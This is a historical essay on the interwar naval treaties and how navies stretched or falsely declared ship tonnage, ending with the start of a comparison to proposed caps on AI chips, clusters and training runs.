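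Britain and France proposed a different bargain in 1928. *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State* presented it to Washington as a replacement for an earlier French compromise. The plan set one maximum total tonnage for cruisers with guns above 6 inches and another for submarines above 600 tons, and both applied equally to every power. Smaller cruisers and submarines would have no limit on total tonnage. The plan would have limited the cruisers the United States wanted but not the ones Britain wanted, and the Americans rejected it.

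At the 1930 London conference, France offered to declare both a total tonnage and a figure for each category of ship, with the right to move perhaps 10 percent from one category to another after giving notice, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. The final treaty let a navy move tonnage only between destroyers and cruisers with 6-inch guns, up to 10 percent of the receiving category's total. Britain could move at most 15,000 tons into destroyers or 19,220 tons into cruisers.

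### London, 1930

The Geneva failure led both governments to prepare more carefully. The new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, crossed the Atlantic in 1929 to meet Hoover, and Hoover (1930), in *Statement About the London Naval Conference*, credited preliminary talks for the success at London. The collapse of the world economy also made all the governments keener to save money. Most importantly, Britain reduced its demand from seventy cruisers to fifty.

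The table gives the totals that the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* set for the three powers to reach by the end of 1936.

| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 18 ships, 180,000 tons | 15 ships, 146,800 tons | 12 ships, 108,400 tons | 60% |
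| Cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 100% |
| Sum | 526,200 tons | 541,700 tons | 367,050 tons | 70% |

The treaty split cruisers by gun calibre, as Britain had wanted at Geneva, and limited the total tonnage of both kinds, as the United States had wanted. It allowed the United States more of the larger type and Britain more of the smaller. For Britain to have thirty-five of the smaller cruisers, and fifty cruisers in all, the smaller ones could average only about 5,500 tons.

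The negotiators also set a rate for exchanging one type for the other. For each of its last three 8-inch cruisers that it gave up, the United States could build 15,166 tons of 6-inch cruisers. An 8-inch ship of 10,000 tons thus counted for about one and a half times its tonnage in 6-inch cruisers. If the United States exchanged all three, its cruiser total would rise from 323,500 tons to 338,998, almost exactly the British 339,000. The rate seems to have been chosen to make the two totals equal, since no sea battle had shown what the two types were worth. The United States chose to keep the 8-inch ships and began one each in 1933, 1934 and 1935, the earliest years the treaty permitted.

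A destroyer could not exceed 1,850 tons or carry a gun above 5.1 inches. A navy could still have filled its whole total with large destroyers, so the treaty limited ships above 1,500 tons to 16 percent of the tonnage. For the United States and Britain that was 24,000 tons each, or about thirteen of the largest ships. Japan's share was 16,880 tons, and its twenty-four Special Type destroyers already weighed more than twice that. Japan could keep them, but it could not begin another destroyer above 1,500 tons until it had reduced its tonnage in such ships to its share.

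The treaty closed the gap for small aircraft carriers such as Japan's *Ryujo* by counting them towards the Washington total, and it barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from mounting guns above 6.1 inches. The powers also agreed to extend the pause in battleship building and to remove nine old battleships from their fleets (five British, three American and one Japanese).

Hoover said the agreement would save the United States up to a billion dollars over six years, compared with the cost of matching the fleet that Britain had asked for at Geneva. He admitted that some navies would have to build in some categories to reach their new totals. The British cabinet had never promised to build the larger fleet, so much of Hoover's saving was on ships that nobody had agreed to pay for. At Churchill's request, a cabinet committee had recommended treating the Geneva figures as a maximum that future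 governments did not have to reach if money was short.

### What navies built under the 1930 totals

The race to build 8-inch cruisers ended. Britain began no more of them, Japan stopped at twelve, and the United States stopped at eighteen. The limit on the number of ships ended the race directly, because a navy could not gain an extra ship by making each one smaller.

The race then moved to cruisers with 6-inch guns. The treaty limited their total tonnage but left the maximum size of each at 10,000 tons. Japan had used up its allowance of 8-inch cruisers, and in 1931 it began *Mogami*, the first of four ships that each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. Japan falsely declared that *Mogami* weighed 8,500 tons. The United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which carried fifteen 6-inch guns on nearly 10,000 tons. Britain, which had hoped to build small cruisers, began the *Southampton*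 class with twelve 6-inch guns on about 9,100 tons.

These ships could rival the 8-inch cruisers at the ranges where their shells were effective. Because the smaller guns fired faster, fifteen of them could fire 3,000 to 4,500 pounds of shell in the time nine 8-inch guns took to fire 2,250. Japan also designed *Mogami* to take heavier guns later. After the treaty expired, Japan replaced the fifteen guns on each of the four ships with ten 8-inch guns, and so gained four heavy cruisers from tonnage it had counted as light.

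This confirmed the British warning at Geneva. Britain's 192,200 tons would have made thirty-five cruisers of about 5,500 tons but only twenty-one *Southamptons*. Under the total limit, each large cruiser reduced the number of ships Britain could have, but Britain still built them because Japan and the United States had. A limit of 7,000 or 8,000 tons per ship would have allowed all three countries to stop building such large cruisers sooner. The negotiators had separated the two classes only by gun calibre, and the guns turned out to be the easiest part of a cruiser to change.

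Destroyers were crowded too. Japan's next class after the Special Type had to stay below 1,500 tons, but its designers still fitted five 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes to ships of about 1,400 tons. The ships were top-heavy, and after *Tomozuru* capsized the navy removed a third of the tubes. The United States built two gunboats, *Erie* and *Charleston*, to fit an exemption for slow warships of up to 2,000 tons and 20 knots with four guns of up to 6.1 inches. Each ship was 2,000 tons, could make 20 knots and carried four 6-inch guns.

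### Why France and Italy stayed outside

France and Italy accepted some of the 1930 treaty's general rules but none of its new totals. Italy demanded equality with France. The Spectator (1930) reported that France claimed the right to 724,479 tons by 1936, up from 681,808 in 1930. Italy had about 361,000 tons, according to Papers Past, so equality would have required Italy to double its fleet, France to halve its own, or some of each. France replied that it had to face Italy in the Mediterranean and Germany in the north at the same time.

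The quarrel was over France's security rather than how to measure ships. France wanted a promise of help against attack before it would accept a smaller navy, and Hoover said the United States could not make that kind of agreement. The two countries kept negotiating after the conference but never settled the matter. In a memorandum published by the Office of the Historian, France argued that any comparison of their building should start from the Washington treaty, and that any other date would be arbitrary.

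Britain could not safely ignore what they built, so the three powers added an escape clause. If a country not bound by the totals began building ships that materially affected a member's security, that member could raise its own total after telling the others how much it needed and why. The others could then raise theirs in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it would otherwise have had to scrap. The increase was specific and small, and the ratio among the three powers remained in place.

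### Japan leaves

The 1930 treaty caused a crisis in Japan. The navy's general staff said the government had overruled it on a question of national defence, and its chief resigned. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi that November, and Hamaguchi later died of the wound. Officers who opposed the treaties gradually took control of the navy, although Japan had received almost exactly the 70 percent of American auxiliary tonnage that its strategists had asked for.

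In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the Washington treaty. At the London conference a year later it demanded a "common upper limit", meaning the same maximum fleet for Japan, Britain and the United States. Norman Davis, who chaired the American delegation, told the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) that this would change the ratio from 5:5:3 to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3. He argued that equal fleets would make Japan superior because the countries had different needs. An American or British fleet had to cover more than one ocean, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. British ministers had used the same reasoning against American equality in 1927. Japan left the conference in January 1936.

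Davis said that after Japan left, all the remaining powers except Britain and the United States refused to renew the limits on total tonnage. The delegates had to choose between limits on single ships and no treaty. He suggested that the looser treaty might last longer, since Japan had denounced the old one as too rigid. Davis was asking senators to approve what he had been able to get, and he admitted that losing the total limits was regrettable.

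### Limits on the single ship alone

The United States, Britain and France signed the treaty on 25 March 1936, and it was to last until the end of 1942. According to the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, it kept the 35,000-ton maximum for battleships but lowered the maximum size of their guns from 16 inches to 14. It cut the maximum for aircraft carriers from 27,000 tons to 23,000. Until 1943, no signatory could begin building a cruiser above 8,000 tons or one with guns above 6.1 inches. Britain finally had the lower limit on the size of each cruiser that it had sought at Geneva, but the treaty did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

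The signatories also agreed not to begin any battleship of less than 17,500 tons, so they could build no new cruisers or battleships between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. The old totals had made such a rule unnecessary, because a ship of 12,000 tons with 8-inch guns would have counted against its navy's battleship total. Once the totals were gone, a navy could have escaped the ban on large cruisers by calling its next one a small battleship, so the treaty needed a minimum size for battleships.

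The 1936 treaty also replaced the totals with an exchange of information. Each government had to announce its building programme every year. At least four months before it laid a keel, it had to give the others the ship's dimensions, engine power, speed, guns and torpedo tubes. Each government would then know which ships the others planned to build, although it could no longer object to the number.

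The negotiators did not fully trust a limit on size to work without one on numbers. A signatory could go back to building 10,000-ton cruisers if the amount of cruiser building by any other country, inside the treaty or outside it, affected its security. Each government could judge this for itself, so the 8,000-ton limit would last only as long as none of them decided that another country was building too many 8,000-ton ships.

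A separate clause covered battleships, carriers and submarines. If a country outside the treaty authorised or built one above the limits, any signatory could give notice that it meant to exceed them too. After three months of consultation, all the signatories would be free to do so.

### From 14 inches to 16, and from 35,000 tons to 45,000

Britain had proposed the 14-inch limit on guns because its designers doubted that a well-balanced ship of 35,000 tons could carry 16-inch guns at the speed navies now wanted. The limit would apply only if all five Washington powers accepted it by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, and the maximum returned to 16 inches.

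The timing hurt Britain most. It planned to lay down ten battleships by 1941, according to Navy General Board, and could not wait for Japan's answer before ordering guns for the first of them. It began five ships of the *King George V* class in the first seven months of 1937, all with 14-inch guns. The United States had started later and was able to switch *North Carolina* and *Washington* to 16-inch guns, but their armour was designed to resist 14-inch shells. The four ships of the *South Dakota* class had both 16-inch guns and armour designed to resist 16-inch shells on 35,000 tons, and an online article on the *Second London Naval Treaty* describes them as short and cramped as a result.

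Rumours had meanwhile reached Washington and London that Japan was planning much larger battleships. In February 1938 the United States, Britain and France asked Japan to state that it would stay within the limits, but Japan declined to give any information. The three governments invoked the escape clause, and in June they raised the limit for a single battleship to 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stop at 40,000 for the time being. The United States used the full 45,000 tons for the *Iowa* class, ordered in 1939.

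Japan had already begun building *Yamato* when the three governments asked. This broke no treaty, because Japan's obligations had ended ten months earlier. *Yamato* carried nine 18.1-inch guns. The naval staff had requested designs for such a ship in 1934, before Japan gave notice that it was leaving. Its planners expected the United States to keep its battleships narrow enough for the Panama Canal's 110-foot-wide locks, and the *Iowas* did have to fit through them. The planners calculated that an American ship of that width could not match one of more than 60,000 tons. Japan hid *Yamato* so well that the Americans did not learn its true size until after the war. The 45,000-ton limit that they and their partners had chosen in 1938 was well below it.

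### How much of the breakdown came from the limits themselves

The sequence of events does not support the conclusion that limits on single ships fail without limits on totals, although the years from 1936 to 1938 seem at first to prove it. Japan announced its departure in 1934, when both kinds of limit covered its battleships, carriers, cruisers and destroyers. It objected above all to the ratio, which existed only in the limits on totals. The powers dropped those limits because Japan would not accept them, and Japan would also have stayed out of any treaty that kept them.

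The countries that stayed mostly kept to the unit caps. Between the start of 1937 and the outbreak of war in September 1939, Britain and the United States laid down eleven battleships. They designed nine to the 35,000-ton limit and gave only two, the British *Lion* and *Temeraire*, the extra weight allowed in 1938. But building sped up. In the previous fifteen years, the two navies had begun only *Nelson* and *Rodney*, and now no limit remained on how many more battleships they could build. Many of the eleven would have been built under any rules, because the building pause had ended, the old fleets were due for replacement, and there was a danger of war.

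The episode does show a particular weakness of unit caps. A limit on totals can survive some building by outsiders, because members can add a matching amount, as Britain did with its old destroyers. But a single very large battleship built by an outsider threatens every ship built to the limit, and several smaller ships may not make up the difference. The members therefore had to raise the cap for everyone and guess how far. In 1938 they had no proof of what Japan was building, so they acted on its refusal to answer a question.

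Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, concludes that the breakdown showed the system to be incomplete, both geographically and technically. That describes the trouble with France, Italy, Germany and the large 6-inch cruisers well, but it explains less about Japan, which had accepted every limit in 1930 and left anyway. Naval Gazing argues that the caps were still worth having, because it was better to face a heavy cruiser a couple of thousand tons over the limit than one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. This is a fair defence of the caps while Japan was a member, but after 1936 the unit cap restrained only countries that did not intend to build a battleship as large as *Yamato*.

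## How tonnage was measured, stretched and misreported

Every tonnage limit depended on weights that each country calculated and announced for its own ships. Foreign navies could count and photograph a rival's ships, but the treaties gave them no way to check what a ship weighed. The United States and Britain interpreted the rules generously in their own favor. Japan, Italy and Germany announced weights they knew were false.

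### Why fuel did not count

Standard displacement left out fuel and reserve boiler water. The obvious alternative, according to Naval Gazing, was to weigh every ship with a fixed share, perhaps half or two-thirds, of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and so needed far more fuel than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

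Suppose an American cruiser needed 3,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one 1,500. If the 10,000-ton limit had included fuel, the Americans would have had 7,000 tons left for the hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italians 8,500. Because it excluded fuel, both had the full 10,000, though the Americans still needed a larger hull. Excluding fuel also helped Britain and Japan, whose ships had long distances to cover, and removed an advantage Italy would have had.

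The two ways of measuring could differ by thousands of tons. Shipscribe, a website of old ship plans, reproduces a 1922 design for turning an American battlecruiser into an aircraft carrier. In that design, the ship weighed 38,830 tons in the navy's "normal" condition, which included part of its fuel, and 33,000 tons by the treaty's definition.

Designers looked for ways to make the uncounted liquids useful in battle. A layer of liquid between the outer hull and the ship's vital spaces reduces torpedo damage by spreading the pressure and slowing fragments. American battleships kept fuel oil in such layers. Britain's *Nelson* had compartments along its sides that the crew could fill with water. Britain did not count this water, which was a generous reading of the treaty, since it exempted only fuel and water for the boilers. Naval Gazing describes the method as keeping the compartments dry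 most of the time so that the water did not have to be counted. MaritimeQuest's *HMS Nelson* gives the ship a standard displacement of 33,950 tons, which is 1,050 below the limit, so counting more than 1,050 tons of water would have put the ship over it.

Submarines take in water to dive and pump it out to surface, so they needed a separate rule. The 1930 treaty, as reproduced by Papers Past, measured them on the surface without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water.

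### What a government had to declare

The 1922 treaty required two notices for each new capital ship or carrier. After laying the keel, a government had to report the date it was laid, the standard displacement, the length at the waterline, the beam (the ship's greatest width) and the average draught (how deep the hull sat in the water). When the ship was finished, the government had to report the completion date and the same measurements, so the other governments would learn of any growth during construction.

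The treaty has no such requirement for cruisers, except those built for a country outside the treaty. Japan would have had to report the weight of a cruiser it built for Siam but not of one it built for itself. The 1930 treaty extended the requirement to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The 1936 London treaty and a 1937 agreement between Britain and Germany both required details of large ships four months before the keel was laid.

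None of these agreements let one government board, measure or dock another's ship. The governments had not fully settled what to weigh, either. In January 1931 Commander Carlyon Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty what it included in a ship's tonnage. According to Hansard (1931), the navy allowed 320 pounds for each sailor with belongings, its own usual number of shells for each gun, and enough provisions for the ship's intended service. The Admiralty did not know what other navies allowed.

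These differences were fairly small. At 320 pounds a head, a crew of 850 weighed about 120 tons. Counting fifty fewer shells for each gun could take about 45 tons off the declared tonnage of a cruiser with eight 8-inch guns. Honest disagreements of this sort might have come to a few hundred tons on a large cruiser, but they could not explain an excess of a thousand tons or more.

A foreign navy could estimate a ship's weight from how deep it floated, but this was harder because the treaty's tonnage figure excluded fuel. Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* gives dimensions for the Japanese cruiser *Mogami* that imply roughly 2,600 tons per metre of draught, if the hull filled about 70 percent of the rectangle around its waterline. The ship could carry about 2,300 tons of oil, so it floated about 0.9 metres deeper with full tanks than with empty ones. An observer who did not know how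 much oil was on board could not tell the oil from the same weight of undeclared steel.

### Stretching, accident and false declaration

The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* are the clearest case of stretching. Naval Gazing reports that designers could not make them effective carriers within the treaty's 33,000-ton limit for converted hulls, so the United States claimed the treaty's 3,000-ton modernisation allowance for each. It listed each ship at 33,000 tons with a note, though each weighed 36,000.

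The claim was doubtful, because the treaty gave the allowance to "retained" ships that a navy reconstructed, and the two carriers were unfinished hulls with their own weight limit. But the Americans made the claim openly, so other governments could have objected. If the pair had counted as 36,000 tons each towards the total limit, the United States would have had only 8,900 tons left after building *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, instead of 14,900, and could not have built the 14,700-ton *Wasp* within the limit.

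The allowance was meant for protection against aircraft and submarines, but on battleships the thicker decks that kept out bombs also kept out shells that fell steeply at long range. A navy with fifteen old battleships could add 45,000 tons in all, more than the weight of a new battleship, though only in decks and bulges. Navies also argued over whether they could increase the elevation of old guns to extend their range. The treaty barred changes to the guns' number, calibre and general type of mounting but set no rule on elevation.

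Japan's *Myoko* class exceeded the treaty limit partly on purpose and partly by accident. Weapons and Warfare describes an original design of exactly 10,000 tons, or 11,850 metric tons in the partly loaded condition that Japan used for trials. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had left out torpedo tubes because they would endanger the ship. The naval staff put them back and added guns and living quarters. It calculated that these changes would add 500 metric tons and went ahead, knowing that the ships would exceed the limit.

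*Nachi*, the first ship to finish, came out 988 metric tons heavier still, so the staff had chosen only about a third of the excess and the rest was error. The error harmed the ship, which sat so low that only 6 feet of its armour belt showed above the water amidships and 1 foot at the ends. Its standard displacement was about 11,250 tons, but Japan reported that the design complied with the treaty.

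The table compares declared and actual standard displacement, in tons.

| Ship | Agreement that applied | Declared | Actual | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 1922 treaty | 9,100 | 9,100 | None |
| *Kent*, County class (Britain) | 1922 treaty | 10,000 | Just under 10,000 | Small margin left unused |
| *Lexington* (United States) | 1922 treaty | 33,000 | 36,000 | Open claim to the modernisation allowance |
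| *Nachi*, *Myoko* class (Japan) | 1922 treaty | 10,000 | 11,250 | Deliberate additions and error, then false declaration |
| *Gorizia*, *Zara* class (Italy) | 1922 treaty | 10,000 | 11,683 | False declaration |
| *Mogami* (Japan) | 1922 and 1930 treaties | 8,500 | About 11,000 in 1935 | False declaration, with further growth |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | 1935 and 1937 agreements with Britain | 26,000 | 31,300 | False declaration |
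| *Admiral Hipper* (Germany) | 1935 and 1937 agreements with Britain | 10,000 | About 14,000 | False declaration |
| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 1935 and 1937 agreements with Britain | 35,000 | 41,700 | False declaration |

The figure for *Gorizia* comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia*. Naval reference works usually put *Admiral Hipper* at about 14,000 tons. Italy gave the *Zara* class side armour almost 6 inches thick, more than the American and French cruisers of the early 1930s had, while keeping eight 8-inch guns and a speed above 30 knots. The Italian designers could hardly have believed that all this would fit within 10,000 tons.

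The false weight reported for the *Myoko* class at first hid only a breach of the limit on single ships, because cruisers had no limit on total tonnage in the 1920s. In 1930 Japan accepted a limit of 108,400 tons for its 8-inch cruisers, a total that counted the four *Myoko* ships at 10,000 tons each. If all four weighed as much as *Nachi*, Japan had 5,000 tons more than the new treaty recorded.

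### The case of *Mogami*

Navypedia reports that Japan, having used up its allowance of 8-inch cruisers, could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers with smaller guns by the end of 1936, after replacing old ships and moving tonnage between categories. The naval staff decided on six ships, four of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900 tons. Japan therefore chose the weight it would declare for each ship to fit the tonnage it had left, regardless of the weight the design turned out to require.

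The staff then asked for a ship that would match its 10,000-ton cruisers and in some respects exceed them. *Mogami* was to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells. Shipyards also had to be able to swap its turrets quickly for ones with 8-inch guns. The designers welded much of the hull to save weight, but their 1931 design still came to 9,500 tons. Japan laid the keel that October and declared a displacement of 8,500 tons.

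The yard launched *Mogami* on 14 March 1934, two days after *Tomozuru* capsized. The navy responded by lowering *Mogami*'s superstructure and removing its aircraft hangar. On trials the hull bent even in slight seas. *Mogami* joined the fleet in July 1935 after repairs. Two months later, the typhoon that struck the Fourth Fleet seriously damaged *Mogami* and its sister *Mikuma*.

The navy stopped work on the other two ships, *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, and redesigned the class in the summer of 1936. Builders replaced most of the welds in heavily loaded parts with rivets, strengthened the hull along its length and added large bulges to the sides. Standard displacement came to 11,200 tons, and top speed fell to 35 knots. The work on all four ships lasted until early 1938.

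*Mogami* had probably weighed almost as much before the rebuilding. Navypedia lists its full load in 1935 as 13,758 tons, 123 less than *Suzuya*'s. *Suzuya*'s standard displacement was 11,200 tons, so if both ships carried similar amounts of fuel and boiler water, *Mogami* displaced about 11,000 tons by the treaty's measure. The official figure of 8,500 tons would leave more than 5,000 tons for fuel and water, but the ship could carry only about 2,300 tons of oil.

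A navy that understates a ship's weight can therefore breach both caps. At 11,000 tons, *Mogami* was 1,000 over the maximum for any cruiser. The understatement also reduces the declared total. If a navy declares *n* ships at *d* tons each and they really weigh *d* + *e*, it conceals *n* × *e* tons. Six ships that are each 2,500 tons heavier than declared conceal 15,000 tons. Japan's 50,955 tons would have been enough for four ships declared at their true weight of 11,000 tons, but the false figure made room for six.

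It is less certain that Japan ever exceeded the 1930 total with these ships. That total applied to completed tonnage at the end of 1936, and only two of the six were complete by then. The weak hulls may have kept Japan within the total on that date by delaying the other four.

The yards replaced the turrets with 8-inch ones between January 1939 and April 1940, after the treaty had expired. *Mogami* and *Mikuma* then displaced 12,400 tons, 46 percent more than Japan had declared.

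### Germany's false figures

Germany's limits came from a separate agreement with Britain. In June 1935 the British government accepted a German fleet 35 percent the size of the British Commonwealth's, according to the notes in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Anglo German Naval Agreement*. Germany generally applied the 35 percent to each category of ship as well as to the whole fleet, so understating a ship's weight also understated how much of that category's allowance Germany had used.

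The agreement let Germany admit to ships it had already secretly begun building. *Naval Expansion*, a July 1935 press report in Papers Past, said two German battlecruisers had been "masquerading" for more than a year as ships of 10,000 tons, the most the peace settlement allowed. These became *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*. On 13 November Captain Erwin Wassner, the German naval attaché in London, told the Admiralty that they would displace 26,000 tons each and measure 226 metres by 30, according to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025).

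This second figure was false too. A German navy memorandum of 18 February 1938 lists ships' actual weights beside those Germany had reported or might report (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, 1938). *Scharnhorst* displaced 31,300 tons instead of 26,000, and *Bismarck* 41,700 instead of 35,000. Prosecutors at Nuremberg read the figures to the court on 27 November 1945 (transcript in PHDN, 1945).

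The navy had given *Scharnhorst*'s true length and beam, which anyone could estimate from photographs, but understated the draught, which was under water and varied with the load. It notified 7.50 metres for *Scharnhorst* instead of 8.55, and 7.90 for *Bismarck* instead of 8.69. The false draughts were fairly consistent with the false tonnages. A ship's underwater hull fills part of a box with the same length, beam and draught. *Bismarck*'s notified figures imply that its hull filled 51 percent of the box, and the true ones imply 55 percent, both of which are believable for a fast battleship.

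Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, did not dispute the violation at his trial. In Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), he said the ships had grown during planning because the navy wanted them to be harder to sink. More internal walls required more steel, which increased the ships' weight and draught. The designers' inexperience also contributed. Germany had reported the original design but not the later growth.

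Some of this is plausible, because many designs of the period grew. But the same memorandum lists three possible false weights, 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000 tons, for planned ships of 56,200 tons that Germany had not yet begun. Nobody could have mistaken those for an outdated design weight. The ratio of actual to notified weight was also close to 1.2 for *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck*, and the 46,850-ton figure would have given nearly the same ratio for the planned ships. Accidental growth would hardly have produced such similar ratios on three designs.

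David Maxwell-Fyfe, the British prosecutor, asked why Germany had not told Britain that the ships had come out heavier for defensive reasons. "I cannot tell you that today," Raeder replied. The memorandum suggests a reason, since it advised against announcing a larger tonnage than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

Raeder's lawyer pointed out that the British and German governments raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons in June 1938, four months after the memorandum. This put *Bismarck*, at 41,700 tons, within the unit cap, but its declared weight of 35,000 tons was still false. *Scharnhorst* had never exceeded the unit cap, because its true weight was below 35,000 tons, so the false figure for that ship affected only the total tonnage and the exchange of information.

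Raeder also testified that Germany had not exceeded its total before the war, and the arithmetic supports this. Germany was allowed 35 percent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships, or 183,750 tons. Its three pocket battleships weighed about 34,000 tons together, by his figure in court. *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau*, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* came to 146,000 tons at their true weights. All seven ships totaled 180,000 tons, 3,750 below the cap, although *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* were still unfinished when war began. Germany appeared to have 31,750 tons left by the declared weights.

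Germany's limit on total cruiser tonnage was tighter. Britain's 8-inch cruisers came to 146,800 tons, so Germany could have 51,380 tons, enough for five cruisers of 10,000 tons but only three of 14,000. Germany began five ships of the *Admiral Hipper* type and completed three, which kept it below the total. At their true weight, finishing the other two would have put it over the limit.

### What rivals found out

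The best-known discovery came by chance. Naval historians report that an explosion of aviation fuel damaged *Gorizia* off Morocco in August 1936, and that it went to the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. A dockyard has to know a ship's draught and underwater shape to settle it safely on blocks, and can calculate its weight from them. The British reportedly found that *Gorizia* was well over 10,000 tons.

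Britain does not appear to have protested publicly. It had little to gain, because the Washington limits would expire within five months and the treaty provided no penalty for reporting a false weight. An offended government could complain, ask for a conference or give notice to end the treaty for everyone, but an extra one or two thousand tons on an Italian cruiser was a poor reason to end it.

A warship on display revealed much less than one in dock. In May 1937 Japan sent *Ashigara*, a sister of *Nachi*, to King George VI's Coronation Review and then on a visit to Germany. According to Weapons and Warfare, it became the most photographed ship of its class. Photographs could show its guns and waterline, but nobody outside the Japanese navy knew how much oil it was carrying.

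The false draught that Germany gave Britain for *Bismarck* in July 1936 also misled British experts about the ship's purpose. Weapons and Warfare reports that British naval constructors took the shallow draught as a sign that Germany meant the ship for the Baltic. By 1937, some intelligence officers suspected that Germany's figures were false. Four days after the Royal Navy sank *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Daily Express (1941) quoted a British officer who had watched it sink and thought it looked nearer 50,000 tons than 35,000. That estimate was close to the ship's weight with full fuel tanks.

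By 1942, American intelligence had learned to distrust Japan's tonnage figures but did not have accurate ones to replace them. An October recognition sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), lists 8,500 tons as official and 14,000 as estimated, and correctly gives the ships ten 8-inch guns. The estimate was about 1,600 tons too high if it was for standard displacement, and about 1,000 too low if it was for the fully loaded ship.

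The sheet's dimensions do not fit its estimate of 14,000 tons. It gives a waterline length of 630 feet, a beam of 59 feet 9 inches and a draught of 14 feet 9 inches. A box of that size holds almost 15,900 tons of sea water. A 14,000-ton ship's hull would have to fill 88 percent of the box, a proportion typical of a barge, while an 8,500-ton ship's would fill 54 percent, which is normal for a cruiser. The analysts probably kept Japan's false dimensions and based their new weight on something else. The sheet also lists 90,000 horsepower, when the engines produced 152,000.

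### Whether evasion changed the balance

Navies could hide extra weight more easily than extra ships. Naval Gazing estimates that a false draught could conceal an excess of perhaps 30 percent, beyond which the cheating became increasingly obvious. *Mogami* was at about that level in 1935, and of the ships in the table only *Admiral Hipper* clearly exceeded it. An extra cruiser needed a slipway for a year or more, a crew of several hundred and a harbour, which foreign attachés were much more likely to notice.

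The hidden tonnage was small compared with Japan's whole fleet. The four *Myokos* were about 5,000 tons over in total and the four *Mogamis* about 10,000. Together, that was about 4 percent of the 367,050 tons that the 1930 treaty allowed Japan for all its cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Applying Hoffman's highest estimate, 3,000 tons of excess per ship, to all twelve of Japan's large cruisers would raise this to about 10 percent. By 1927 the United States had fallen behind Japan by more than that in modern cruisers because it had built fewer. Costlow notes that American leaders sometimes chose not to build up to the treaty limits because they feared provoking an arms race.

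Some of the extra weight did not make the ships better at fighting. Much of the weight the navy added to *Mogami* in 1936 was there to strengthen the hull and keep the ship stable, and the ship lost 2 knots. *Nachi* was overweight by accident, so it sat lower in the water, which put useful armour below the waterline. Japan gained more from the weight it chose to add, such as *Nachi*'s torpedo tubes.

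Understating a ship's weight could matter more in a fight between two ships. *Bismarck*'s undeclared 6,700 tons helped make it very hard to sink, while British designers had kept the *King George V* class to 35,000 tons. In May 1941 *Bismarck* sank *Hood* and damaged *Prince of Wales*, a new ship of that class. The British then hunted it down with several battleships, two aircraft carriers and many cruisers and destroyers. Germany's false figures had not hidden how few battleships it had, and Britain could use its larger fleet.

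False declarations may also have made rivals build more than they needed to. Japan declared the cruiser *Mogami* at 8,500 tons, which would have been remarkably light for a ship with fifteen guns, good armour and a speed of 37 knots. The British and Americans answered with large cruisers of their own. The *Mogami* actually weighed more than declared, but a rival who believed the figure would have concluded that Japan's designers were far ahead, and might have asked for still better ships in reply.

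Converting the *Mogamis* to 8-inch guns affected the balance more than their extra tonnage alone did. The four converted ships raised Japan's number of 8-inch cruisers from twelve to sixteen. *Tone* and *Chikuma*, the last two of the six cruisers planned in 1931, also received 8-inch guns and weighed about 11,200 tons each. Japan therefore entered the war in 1941 with eighteen 8-inch cruisers, as many as the United States. While the treaty was in force, foreign navies had counted all six added ships in the category for smaller guns. The false weight helped make the change of category possible, because a cruiser that really weighed 8,500 tons could hardly have carried ten 8-inch guns with the same armour and speed.

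## AI proposals that limit chips, clusters and training runs

Governments could limit the production of AI chips, their ownership by countries or companies, the clusters that operators build from them, or the training runs that developers do on them. People often call all four kinds of limit "compute caps", but they restrict different things, and not all of them resemble the naval limits.

### Four kinds of limit

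| Limit | What it restricts | Closest naval limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-stock cap | AI chips that a country or company may hold | Total tonnage of a fleet |
| Production cap | AI chips that factories may make in a year | Timetable for laying down new battleships |
| Cluster cap | Number or combined speed of chips linked in one place | None |
| Per-run cap | FLOP used in one training run | Maximum size of one ship |

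A cap on a country's total stock of AI chips works like the treaty's limits on total tonnage. If the cap counts chips in H100-equivalents, the country can hold a few fast chips or many slow ones, as long as the total stays within the cap.

A cap on chip production limits the world's stock gradually, as old chips wear out or stop being worth the electricity they use. If factories make one million H100-equivalents a year and each lasts five years, the stock levels off at five million. But the cap does not determine which countries hold the chips. The large navies of the 1920s mostly built their ships at home, so limiting construction also limited what each navy owned. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips and sells them abroad, so a quota on Taiwan's factories would not set how many the United States or China had.

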